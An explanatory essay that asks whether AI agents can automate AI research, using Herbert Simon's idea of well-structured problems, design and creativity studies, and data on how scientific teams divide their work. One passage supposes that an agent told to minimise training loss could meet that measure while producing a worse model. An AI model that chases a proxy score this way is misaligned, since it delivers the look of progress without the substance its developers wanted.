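# Does automating AI research depend on how much of it consists of well-structured problems?

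## What is being asked, and what is a well-structured problem?

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Language models are AI programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Until a few years ago people did all AI research, but the companies that build the leading language models now give a growing part of it to the models themselves. If models did all of it, each generation could develop a more capable successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that this would bring an "intelligence explosion", and companies now plan for something like it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that OpenAI has announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack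 Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

A common reason to doubt that AI research can be automated is the kind of work it involves. AI systems do best on tasks with a definite goal and a quick, mechanical check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Some AI research is like that, but researchers also have to work out which question to ask, or whether a surprising result means anything, and they have no known answers to check these judgments against. The question is how much of the work is of this second kind, and whether it would hold back AI that improves AI. The usual terms come from Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and early AI researcher, who distinguished well-structured from ill-structured problems half a century ago.

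### What AI researchers do

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. A later stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

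Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company and groups the work around this process into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Companies seldom publish a full account of the cycle. One exception is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a first-hand record of how a small team made SmolLM3, an openly available model.

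The team first decided that the model should fit on a phone, handle several languages and do well at mathematics and code. Given those goals and about three months to work, they chose a size of 3 billion parameters. They took a proven design as the baseline and tested possible changes to it in ablations, small trial runs that change one thing and hold everything else constant. They ran more than a hundred of these. A typical ablation trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The final model was trained on 11 trillion tokens.

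The main run then illustrated why somebody has to read the results. After one trillion tokens, the loss curve looked fine, but the model's scores on test questions were lower than the team expected from the record of its previous, smaller model. The team traced the problem to a bug that had given half of the parameters bad starting values, and restarted the run from the beginning.

Ablations and debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours on this project, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Companies devote a much larger share to exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies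 never released. These figures are not quite comparable with Hugging Face's, which cover only the pretraining of one model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's spending on research computing. Still, leading companies spend most of their research computing budget on finding out what to do.

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how they worked. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were vital, but their descriptions suggested that these took little time compared with writing and debugging code, which occupied much of the day even for senior researchers. Those interviews predate agents that can do much of the coding. Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish research engineers from research scientists. The engineers implement experiments, keep them from crashing and make them efficient, while the scientists come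 up with hypotheses, design the experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time.

### Agents and the closing of the loop

An AI agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it, reading the output and trying again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) stress that a model is an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once.

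How much a company can leave to an agent depends on the task. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how assignments change as an employee gains experience. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and devises the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude no longer needs people to supply the method, but its judgment about which goals to choose still has large gaps.

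Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better against a fixed, external standard. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern bounded self-refinement, usually with a person auditing the outcome. So the evidence that AI can improve AI, though plentiful, is mostly about improvement toward a goal that somebody else has set.

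### Simon's six characteristics

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) asked whether AI could solve the problems people called ill-structured. He began by listing six characteristics that a well-structured problem would have. He described them abstractly, but each has an example in machine learning.

1. **There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.** A Python function either passes its test cases or fails them. "Works well as an assistant" has no such test. Hugging Face's team therefore also chatted with unfinished versions of their model, and in doing so found that their own software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that steer a model) from the training data.

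2. **The solver can describe the starting point, the goal and everything in between in a common format.** Simon called this format a problem space. For someone tuning a training run it is a settings file that lists the number of layers, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the proportions of web text, code and mathematics. Every candidate run is one version of the file.

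3. **The solver can describe the possible moves as well, including moves it might consider and could not make.** Changing one entry in the settings file is a move. Doubling the size of the model might be worth thinking about even if the result would not fit in the memory of the available chips.

4. **Anything the solver may learn along the way fits such a format.** The scores from a series of runs at different learning rates fit, since each score belongs to a setting. Other knowledge does not. Training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, and Hugging Face's explanation is that the papers' narrow academic style is far from the varied text that models learn best from. The settings file has no entry for prose style.

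5. **If the solution has to work in the outside world, the solver's picture of that world is accurate.** Timing a program on the machines that will run it meets this condition. Training a small model to find out which data would suit a large one does not. The small model's score is a proxy measure, something easy to measure that stands in for what researchers want to know.

6. **All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.** A team could find the best mixture of data by training a full-size model on every candidate mixture. The main run of SmolLM3 occupied 384 GPUs for 30 days, so nobody will.

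Simon thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible, and did not offer the list as one. A problem is well structured "to the extent that" it has some or all of these characteristics, which puts problems on a continuum. Where a problem falls also depends on who is solving it, because what is practicable varies with the solver's computing power and, he added, patience. The same question becomes better structured when the training run needed to answer it takes an hour instead of a month.

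Whether a problem is well structured also depends on how much work is counted as one problem. Simon used chess as an example. The rules determine the best move in principle, but no player can calculate it, so a chess program picks the move with the best approximate score. Choosing one move this way is a well-structured problem, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem, so Simon called chess well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. The same is true of training a model. Each ablation has a clear question and a numerical result, but the choice of which hundred to run has neither. A count of the well-structured tasks in AI research will therefore be higher if the work is divided into smaller pieces.

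Later writers tend to reduce the continuum to two categories. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026), for instance, contrasts problems that have clear goals, methods and criteria of success with problems that somebody must formulate before anyone can attempt them, and places much of problem finding (noticing, choosing and formulating a question) in the second category. This is harmless as shorthand, but it leaves out the fact that a problem's structure depends on the solver, and with it Simon's conclusion that ill-structured problems require no new kind of process.

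### Three properties that come apart

People arguing about automation often conflate three properties of a task: whether someone has supplied the goal, whether a machine can check success, and whether the check is quick and inexpensive. Toner and colleagues follow common usage when they call a task "messy" if it has an imprecise specification, depends on a lot of context, involves other people or has success criteria that are hard to measure. This definition suits office work, but it combines several obstacles that might be overcome at different times and for different reasons.

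A task can have a goal but no mechanical check, such as "make the model a better assistant". A task can also have both but be slow to check. For example, the only conclusive check of a training recipe is a full-scale run. A quick mechanical check may also measure the wrong thing. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, and that this doesn't make the model more capable. An agent told to minimize the loss would have a goal and an instant check, but might produce a worse model.

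Mechanical checks also differ in how far they can be trusted. A verifier is a procedure, usually automatic, that scores a proposed solution. Chen and colleagues use the word only for procedures that come with guarantees, such as proof checkers. They use "judge" for a language model that grades another model's work. Toner and colleagues report that companies already use such judges on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. A judge can grade work on almost any task, but its verdict may be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' view, even with a perfect verifier, somebody must first choose what is worth checking.

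Three tasks show how the properties combine.

The simplest case is making a given training program run faster. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on this by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and repeats. This is a fixed-score task, meaning that its goal and measure of success exist before the agent starts.

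Inventing a better training method is harder to classify. A company can easily state the goal, such as a higher score from the same amount of computation, and a machine can calculate the score. But some candidate methods haven't been thought of yet, and the affordable check is a small trial run. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is to rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, and to run a longer trial before trusting a change that helps. One of Owen's interviewees, however, described training methods that had never worked on small models and now worked at large scale. If such cases are common, relying on small trials will lead researchers to discard some of the best ideas.

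The third task is deciding what a team should study next, which means choosing the goal itself. This calls for research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Hugging Face's team write that many training projects fail because someone decided to train a model they did not need, and no amount of clean code would have saved those projects.

| Task | Is the goal given? | Can a machine check success? | Is the check quick and cheap? |
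|---|---|---|---|
| Make a given training program run faster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invent a better training method | Mostly | Partly, through test scores that stand in for ability | Only on small models, which can mislead |
| Decide what a team should study next | No | No | No; results come late, and the rejected options never get a trial |

Both of the lower rows contain open-ended work, in which the agent must decide what to try, what counts as evidence or when it has answered the question. They are open-ended for different reasons. More computing power would make a training method easier to test, but a team would still have to decide what it ought to want.

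### The argument in premises

People who expect human judgment to remain the limit on AI progress rely, more or less openly, on an argument of this form:

1. AI automates well-structured work first.
2. A sizeable part of AI research is ill-structured.
3. Nobody can skip that part, or replace it with something else.
4. So the ill-structured part limits the pace of the whole.

Giving the same agents both fixed-score and open-ended research tasks helps test the claim about order. One comparison would not be enough, because "first" doesn't specify how long the delay is. If agents master open-ended tasks only a few months after fixed-score ones, all four statements could be true but hardly matter. The important questions are whether the gap closes from one generation of models to the next, and whether companies can train research judgment the way they train coding. Anthropic raises the possibility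 that taste is another skill that models lack at first and later acquire.

One can estimate how much of AI research is ill-structured from inventories of tasks, records of how researchers spend their days, and the history of past advances. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) takes the strong position that the real obstacle in everyday science, for students and machines alike, is formulating the problem rather than solving ready-made optimization problems. Estimates of the ill-structured share will depend on the unit of analysis, as Simon's chess example suggests, and on whether one counts hours, tasks or contribution to the result. For example, by Owen's account, planning would make up a small share of the hours despite its high importance.

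Running many experiments might partly replace judgment, since a team that can try a thousand ideas has less need to know beforehand which ten are good. Favaro and Clark argue along these lines that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. To test this, we could look at where the most important improvements came from, and at what happens when agents search widely with little guidance. The resources each trial takes also matter, because a thousand small trials do not help if only large ones are informative. Epoch AI adds that AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, in which case some of today's tasks would disappear.

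The conclusion rests on the idea of a bottleneck, a part of a process that limits the speed of the whole, however fast the other parts become. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck as Claude has written more of the code. How much a bottleneck slows the whole process depends on how much work is left in it. The most direct evidence of this effect would be the pace of AI progress as companies automate more of their research.

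We may not be able to settle the question in advance. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe fell roughly into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other an early plateau, and each could explain away the other's evidence. When models fumbled with a mouse and keyboard, one camp blamed a lack of general intelligence and the other blamed poor software tools. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting research strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the last two, and they warn that signs of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation.

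## Do ill-structured problems need a different kind of thinking?

If ill-structured problems required a kind of thinking that machines lack, machines could automate only the well-structured part of research. Simon argued that ill-structured problems don't require it, because people solve them by turning them, one piece at a time, into well-structured ones, and a computer program could do the same. Design theorists have objected that this misdescribes how designers work, and some psychologists have objected that it leaves out the most creative step, which is finding the problem.

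### How an architect makes a problem solvable

Simon's main example was designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test for a good design and cannot list all the options. The roof might be a truss or a geodesic dome, for example, and the walls might be wood, field stone or ice. The client supplies some needs and a budget, but these leave most of the house undecided.

The architect then divides the task into designing a floor plan and a structure. The structure needs a roof and utilities, and the utilities include a heating system. Each part brings to mind requirements that nobody mentioned at the start. When the architect gets to the heating, for example, he remembers or looks up that the house should stay at 70 degrees when it is minus 5 outside, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. He now has a definite question that a calculation can answer, so choosing the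 heating system has become a well-structured problem, although designing the house has not.

Simon sketched a machine that would work in this way. One component solves the current well-structured problem. A second component compares the state of the work with a large memory. When it recognizes something, it retrieves related facts, goals or options and adds them to the problem, and the first component continues with the changed problem. The two have to alternate because the problem solver can use only a few pieces of information at a time, so most of what is in memory is irrelevant at any given moment.

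Simon acknowledged that, with this method, a decision about one part can spoil another part that seemed finished, and the architect may not notice. Architects are trained to divide the work into pieces that affect each other as little as possible. The order matters too, since an architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

Organizations work similarly. Simon quoted a 1923 description by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord stated in general terms the speed, armor and guns he wanted. Naval constructors drew up rough schemes, engineers placed the machinery, and ordnance officers placed the guns. About fourteen departments eventually took part, and met to agree on compromises when their requirements conflicted. Groups of specialists did the job of the architect's memory. Each group had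 a fairly clear task, but nobody could have written the full specification at the start. Hugging Face's team similarly turned their general goals for SmolLM3 into a series of small experiments.

### Why chess and theorem proving are less well-structured than they look

Simon also argued that if the standard examples of well-structured problems are partly ill-structured, then programs that handle them have already been dealing with ill-structured problems.

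Finding a proof in formal logic may not be a well-structured problem, even though a machine can check any proposed proof, because someone looking for a proof doesn't stay within the formal rules. They may work backwards from a statement they haven't proved, try an idea on a simple model, or borrow the method of a similar proof. Nobody can list all these resources in advance. If a new one can occur to the solver halfway through, the problem no longer has the fixed format that a well-structured problem requires. Simon noted that the theorem-proving programs of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems, and that what people called ingenuity generally meant leaving the original format. Some programs could already do this to a degree, for example by reasoning from analogies.

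Over a whole game of chess, the player's problem keeps changing for the same reasons as the architect's. Each new position brings a different handful of moves to mind, much as the heating system brought its own requirements. Simon concluded that the problems people meet in the world are ill structured, and become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

This invites the objection that the person who prepares the problem does the hard part. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell replied that if preparation were the only hard part, someone given a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one difficult, because the preparation would carry over to the rest. But Simon conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them once they are structured. The reply shows that prepared problems can still be hard, but the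 more pressing question for automating research is whether machines can do the preparing. Simon had only small examples of this, such as a program he wrote with John R. Hayes that read simple puzzle instructions in English and converted them into a form that a problem-solving program could use.

Simon concluded that AI needed no new kind of process. Ill-structured problems perhaps differed from well-structured ones only in the amount of potentially relevant knowledge. The programs of 1973 lacked a very large memory that could supply the right information at the right moment.

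This argument combines two claims. The first, that the methods of 1973 would be enough, looks wrong, because Simon expected engineers to build an organized store of facts, while today's language models acquire their knowledge through training. The second, that ill-structured problems need no separate method, has held up better. The same language model can write a function that passes its tests and draft a plan for a research project, and it produces both one token at a time, though the plan may be much worse than the function.

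### What designers do differently

Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, looked for differences in how people tackle the two kinds of problem. He recorded professional designers thinking aloud for two to three hours. An architect designed an automated post office for a university campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a course on a piece of software. Goel compared them with two students whom Newell and Simon had recorded solving a letter-arithmetic puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5.

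The puzzle solvers reached 41% of their statements by explicit deduction, compared with 1.3% for the designers. Most of what the designers said came from memory or looser kinds of inference. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and the puzzle has only six columns, but the puzzle's columns were more tightly connected. One puzzle solver made 6 of the 30 possible links between columns, or 20%, while the architect made about 83 of 1,122 between parts, or 7.4%.

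Goel attributes this to the different kinds of constraints in the two tasks. Rules define a puzzle or game, so a chess player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. Most constraints in design are negotiable. If an architect persuades a client to renovate an old house instead of building a new one, the work is still architecture. The designers Goel studied tried to change the assignment, usually toward something they already knew how to do. They also kept their early ideas and developed them, while a puzzle solver who reached a dead end had to go back and try another path.

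The comparison is small, and it compares professionals with students, so expertise may account for some of the difference. Goel also acknowledged that single steps in the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. The differences appear in how people organize the steps. This is close to what Simon would have predicted, since he thought the small parts of a design problem were well structured, and the designers' heavy use of memory fits his description of the architect. Goel's results support the claim that design follows a different pattern from puzzle solving more strongly than the claim that it needs a different basic process.

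Negotiable constraints still matter for AI research. A researcher asked to raise a model's score on a test may conclude that the test measures the wrong thing and ask the team to replace it. An agent that treats the test as fixed will never suggest this, however well it reasons.

Goel also drew on the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who wrote that design problems have no right or wrong answers, only better and worse ones. Rittel and Webber are known for calling complex, poorly defined problems of this sort, such as those city planners face, "wicked problems". Goel adds that mistakes in design can cost money or kill people, and that designers get no immediate feedback from the world, so they have to simulate it.

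Better simulations and cheaper trials would help with slow feedback and costly mistakes, but they would not resolve disagreements about what counts as better. Much of AI research doesn't involve such disagreements. For example, there is a right answer to whether a new training method produces a lower loss at full scale, even if finding it is expensive. But deciding what kind of assistant a company ought to build is a wicked problem, because people with different interests will judge the answer differently.

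### Is Simon's argument circular?

Simon wrote that the architect's problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one as the architect recalls what he knows. Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, objects that Simon gave no evidence for this. In Dorst's reading, Simon assumed that people can solve only well-structured problems and inferred that any problem an architect solves must have become one. Dorst also points out that well-structured and ill-structured problems can differ even if it is hard to draw a line between them. And if the conversion is such a large part of the work, a theory of problem solving has to explain it. Simon's diagram of his machine has a box for "noticing and evoking", but he left open how it would work.

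Dorst, by contrast, concludes from a study of designers he carried out with Nigel Cross that the problem and the solution develop together in design. A designer tries a partial solution, sees the problem differently, and keeps revising both until they match. If he is right, there may be no fixed problem to solve until late in the process.

He also borrows an example from the management scholar Armand Hatchuel. A group of friends can look for a good film in town on a Saturday night, or they can decide to have a party. Choosing a film is problem solving, because the films already exist. To have a party, they must work out what sort of party it could be, find out what they need to learn, and agree on a way of deciding together. Hatchuel thinks that planning the party includes problem solving but can't be reduced to it.

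Simon could have accepted much of this, since his architect's problem also changes at every step. He and Dorst disagree over whether changing the problem is itself a search that a program could carry out. Dorst is right that Simon's 1973 paper is where he asserted that it is, more than he demonstrated it. But Dorst concedes that Simon's critics had not produced a fundamentally different framework, and Simon's was still a dominant one in design research in 2006. Dorst calls his own alternative, in which designers resolve conflicts between different ways of thinking, a "fledgling" theory.

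Research on creativity had reached a similar point. In *Cognitive Processes in Creativity*, Hayes (1990) reviewed the idea that creative work involves a special mental process and found that writers attacked it far more often than they defended it. None of the proposed processes had much evidence behind it. Hayes had worked closely with Simon and was hardly neutral, but he had data on what creative work does require. He examined the careers of 76 famous composers and more than 500 of their notable works. Only three works dated from before the composer's tenth year of serious involvement with music, and those came in years eight and nine. One would expect such a long preparation if creative people depend on a large store of knowledge that they learn to recognize and use.

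### The art-student experiment

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi thought that Simon's approach missed an earlier step, formulating the problem. They distinguished presented problems, which are already stated, from discovered problems, which somebody has to formulate first. Their best-known evidence comes from a 1964 experiment with students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago.

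Sawyer, a creativity researcher and former student of Csikszentmihalyi's, describes the procedure in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Thirty-one students came one at a time to a studio that held 27 objects, including grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student chose as many objects as they liked, arranged them on an empty table and had an hour to draw them while a researcher took notes. About half the students chose quickly and seemed to know from the start what they would draw. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, switched materials and began again. Some spent 50 minutes this way and had to rush to finish.

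The researchers treated this exploration as a sign of problem finding. A panel of art critics judged that the students who explored more made more original and aesthetically compelling drawings. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi report in *Encontrar problemas y creatividad* (1984), a Spanish translation of a chapter from their 1976 book *The Creative Vision*, that students who settled on their problem soon after starting made less original drawings than those who kept it open. The more original students also tried more techniques and were less sure at the end that they had finished.

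Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum collections. Those who had explored more in the experiment were far more successful. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art altogether. (An older account by Sawyer, which a Dutch arts university republished as HKU's *Problem finding in art*, says that the researchers traced all 31 students and that about half had given up art.)

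The link between behavior in a single hour and careers five years later is striking, but the sample was small and there are other possible explanations. Students who cared more about art may have explored more and also been more determined to stay in the profession. Later results are mixed. According to HKU, a 1985 study found that problem finding also predicted more original writing by middle-school students. A University of British Columbia study, *Children's problem finding and creative responses in and between reading and art*, found that children's creative responses to reading correlated with the predictions they made about the material, but not with how much they physically investigated it, which was the behavior that had stood out in Chicago.

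Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi went much further. They concluded that the ability to formulate problems was of a different order from reasoning or memory, and that it involved the whole person. In their view, artists turn vague tensions in their own lives into problems they can work on. One artist, for instance, was building sets of sharp moving blades, which the researchers connected with his feeling that his father threatened his development. They accepted that information-processing machines were the supreme problem solvers of the day, but wrote that discoveries depend on people who can turn such tensions into meaningful problems.

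The drawings don't establish this. A student who keeps rearranging objects might just be searching longer, which programs do well. The same chapter describes a 1974 experiment in which 60 people had to pose problems about a collection of objects. They produced between 2 and 31 problems each, and the quality was related to ordinary measures of thinking and concept formation, which would be odd if problem finding were a separate faculty. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi also doubted that anyone could devise a general test of the ability, because it seemed to depend on deep knowledge of a particular field. Simon would have agreed with them on this point.

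### Programs that rediscovered scientific laws

*The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) argues that finding a problem is itself a kind of problem solving. Simon's example is a person gathering wildflowers who notices something golden in the rocks, and so finds a new problem while working on an old one. This requires only surprise, which occurs when facts contradict an expectation.

He gave his own career as an example. In 1935, as a student, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who led activities on them. He had learned in economics that officials should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same benefit. Nobody was doing this, and he couldn't see how anybody could, since there was no way to compare the benefits. So he asked how people make decisions when they can't calculate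 the best one. The question led to the theory of bounded rationality, for which he is best known, and 52 years later he wrote that he had never needed to find another problem.

Simon and his colleagues wrote programs to show that such steps need nothing mysterious. BACON looked for laws in tables of numbers. Hayes lists the rules of an early version:

- Look for a quantity that stays constant.
- Look for a linear relation between two quantities.
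- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, consider their product.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). Distance and period rise together, so the program computes the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

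| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON also found Ohm's law, Boyle's law and one of Galileo's laws when people gave it suitable data. That is a large condition, because somebody had to suspect that distances and periods were related, measure them, and put only those two columns in the table. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's contrast between machines and people applies here, because BACON worked on a presented problem. Hayes, who was sympathetic to the project, similarly argued that even if a scientist did discover a law by following these rules, we would still want to know what led them to look at those data.

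Simon knew that suitable data are hard to come by, and compared this to a recipe for rabbit stew that begins by telling the cook to catch a rabbit. He had come across such data himself in about 1936, when he read that the second most common word in a book occurs roughly half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. He did not find an explanation until 1954. He later thought he had found the formula much as BACON would have, but he could not explain why he had pictured water cascading from pool to pool, which helped him work out the mechanism behind the formula. At least three other people had independently reached similar explanations, though, which suggests that the discovery did not depend on something unique to Simon.

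KEKADA, which Simon wrote with Deepak Kulkarni, is a better answer to the objection. It simulated the research strategy of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who discovered how the body makes urea. When a result differed from what its existing knowledge implied, KEKADA set itself the task of explaining the difference. That is a simple form of problem finding, because the new question came from the program's own work. People had supplied the starting knowledge and the original topic, but a person or program that is given a first problem can still find a better one. Simon was in much the same position in 1935, when his professor was already studying how school boards worked with city governments.

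Still, explaining an anomaly is easier than deciding that it is worth years of work. When Ivan Pavlov was studying digestion, his dogs began to salivate before they had any food in their mouths, which interfered with the experiment. Against his colleagues' advice, he dropped the study to investigate the salivation, and discovered the conditioned reflex. KEKADA could respond to such an anomaly, but Pavlov also had to judge that it was worth more than the work he was giving up. Simon admitted that he and Kulkarni had not yet investigated what KEKADA would need to get from a puzzle about Milwaukee's budget to the theory of bounded rationality.

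According to Hayes, researchers knew very little about what makes some people better at this. He suggested that it helps to have deep knowledge of the field, unusual knowledge from outside it, and skill at finding flaws in existing work. A program could have any of these. But his review also contains some support for Csikszentmihalyi. Motivation distinguished highly creative people from others in their profession, whereas no measure of cognitive ability reliably did. Creative people worked harder and preferred to set their own agenda. An agent can work for as long as someone pays for the computing, but it's less clear what would lead it to drop the question it was given.

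### What each view predicts about research agents

If Simon was right, AI agents should get better at ill-structured research as they gain knowledge and as experiments become cheaper, and no particular ability should stay out of reach. Their failures should resemble the architect's, such as a forgotten requirement or two parts that don't fit together. Better memory and faster feedback should make these failures rarer. Simon also foresaw a more stubborn difficulty, that a solver interprets new information using the concepts it already has, which tends to preserve existing ways of stating a problem. An agent that has learned from published research might therefore explain away a result that should change its question.

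If Csikszentmihalyi is right, agents will keep getting better at solving problems presented to them, but not much better at discovering new ones. Given a broad topic, they would settle early on a familiar question and answer it competently, like the students who knew what they would draw as soon as they saw the table. More computing power would produce more answers of the same sort, and people would still have to supply the original questions.

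Goel's and Dorst's work suggests that it matters a lot whether an agent may change its assignment. An agent that does well when the goal is fixed could do badly when the goal turns out to be mistaken, and tests that never allow the goal to change would not reveal this weakness.

Researchers could adapt the Chicago experiment to compare these views. They could give agents a broad topic, then record how late each one settles on its final question and whether it changes course after an unexpected result. Experts could rate the questions without knowing who or what had posed them. On Simon's view, the ratings should rise along with the models' other abilities, whereas on Csikszentmihalyi's they should lag further behind with each generation of models. Even if the ratings keep pace, people could still be choosing the questions for a long time, because Simon didn't estimate how much knowledge or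 computing power the task would take.

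## How is scientific work divided among people?

People can keep choosing the questions while agents run the experiments only if the two jobs can be separated. Scientists already separate them to some extent. A laboratory head may decide what to study and leave the bench work to students. Many journals also publish contribution statements, which list what each author did and give a rough picture of who conceives studies and who carries them out.

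### Who gets credit for which tasks

In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (2016), Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues analyzed 87,002 articles from the open-access publisher PLOS, which asked authors to say who had done each of five tasks. The percentages below are shares of 632,799 author-paper pairs, and they add up to more than 100 because most authors did several tasks.

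| Task | Share of authors credited | Average years since the author's first paper |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Contributed materials or tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |

Almost as many authors were credited with conceiving a study as with performing the experiments, so these teams did not consist of one person who planned the work and many who carried it out. Authors differed in which tasks they combined. Those with only one task most often performed experiments and rarely designed the study or wrote the paper. First authors, who usually lead the project, did more than 82% of the tasks on average, so most of them must have both designed and performed experiments.

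The division also varied by field. In biomedical research and clinical medicine, at most 10% of authors did all five tasks, compared with about 25% in mathematics and physics. The two medical fields supplied 88% of the articles, so the averages mostly reflect those fields. In physics, tasks may look evenly spread among authors more because physicists customarily share credit generously than because they share the work.

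Contribution statements are self-reported and negotiated among coauthors, so a powerful professor may get credit for a student's idea. They also record only whether an author did a task, so an hour's conversation counts the same as a year's work. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, avoided self-reports by looking for traces of each author in the source files of more than 730,000 papers. Scientists who write in LaTeX, a typesetting system, define their own shortcuts, which can help identify who wrote each section. First authors concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors, typically the heads of laboratories, mainly wrote introductions and discussions. This is good independent evidence of a division between technical and conceptual work, although the person who writes the introduction may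 not be the one who had the idea.

### What happens when teams grow

An AI company can add agents to a project much more easily than a laboratory can add people, so it matters which tasks grow with team size. In *The Division of Labor in Teams*, Haeussler and Sauermann (2016) studied 12,995 papers with 83,727 authors in the journal PLOS ONE. About 21% of authors were specialists, defined here as people who did no more than a fifth of the tasks listed on their paper, and almost 30% were generalists, who did more than 60%.

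*Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), a summary of the published version of the study, reports that the share of specialists rose with team size but leveled off at around 30% in teams of 15. The share of generalists, who worked on most parts of a project, leveled off at around 18% in teams of 10. Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that generalists help to coordinate the others and combine their work.

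As team size increased, the number of people performing experiments grew faster than the number writing the paper. In teams of two, 90% of members helped write the paper and 63% performed experiments. In teams of twenty, 32% helped write and 51% performed experiments. The number of writers therefore rose from 1.8 to 6.4, while the number of experimenters rose from about 1.3 to 10.2. Conceiving the study followed much the same pattern as writing.

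Haeussler and Sauermann offer two possible explanations, which have opposite implications for automation. One is that a study needs about the same amount of conceptual work however large it is. In that case, a few people could direct far more experiments than they do now, and their share of the labor would shrink as agents took on the rest. The other is that conceptual work is hard to divide among people. If so, adding people or agents would not speed it up, and it could delay the rest of the research. Contribution statements fit both explanations because they don't record how long anyone spent thinking.

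### From doing experiments to directing them

The ages in the table suggest that scientists move from performing experiments to designing them. In *Task specialization across research careers*, Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020) tried to follow this shift over whole careers. They trained a statistical model on 70,694 PLOS papers in medicine and the life sciences to predict an author's tasks from information such as their place in the author list, their publication rate and the years since their first paper. They then applied the model to more than 6 million papers, most without contribution statements, by 222,925 scientists.

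Scientists fell into three profiles: leaders, who designed studies and wrote papers but seldom performed experiments; specialists, who performed experiments and analyzed data; and supporting scientists, who did less of everything. The leader profile appeared only after scientists' first five years of publishing. Among scientists in years 5 to 15, 84% of leaders reached the next career stage, compared with 30% of specialists and 16% of supporting scientists.

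The size of that gap is hard to interpret. The model used the length of a scientist's career and their publication rate to predict who was designing studies, so it would tend to label people with long, productive careers as leaders whatever they did. The study also offers only weak evidence that scientists learn judgment by doing experiments. Of those who reached the final career stage, 98% had started out as specialists, but so had about 85% of all junior scientists, including the many who never led anything.

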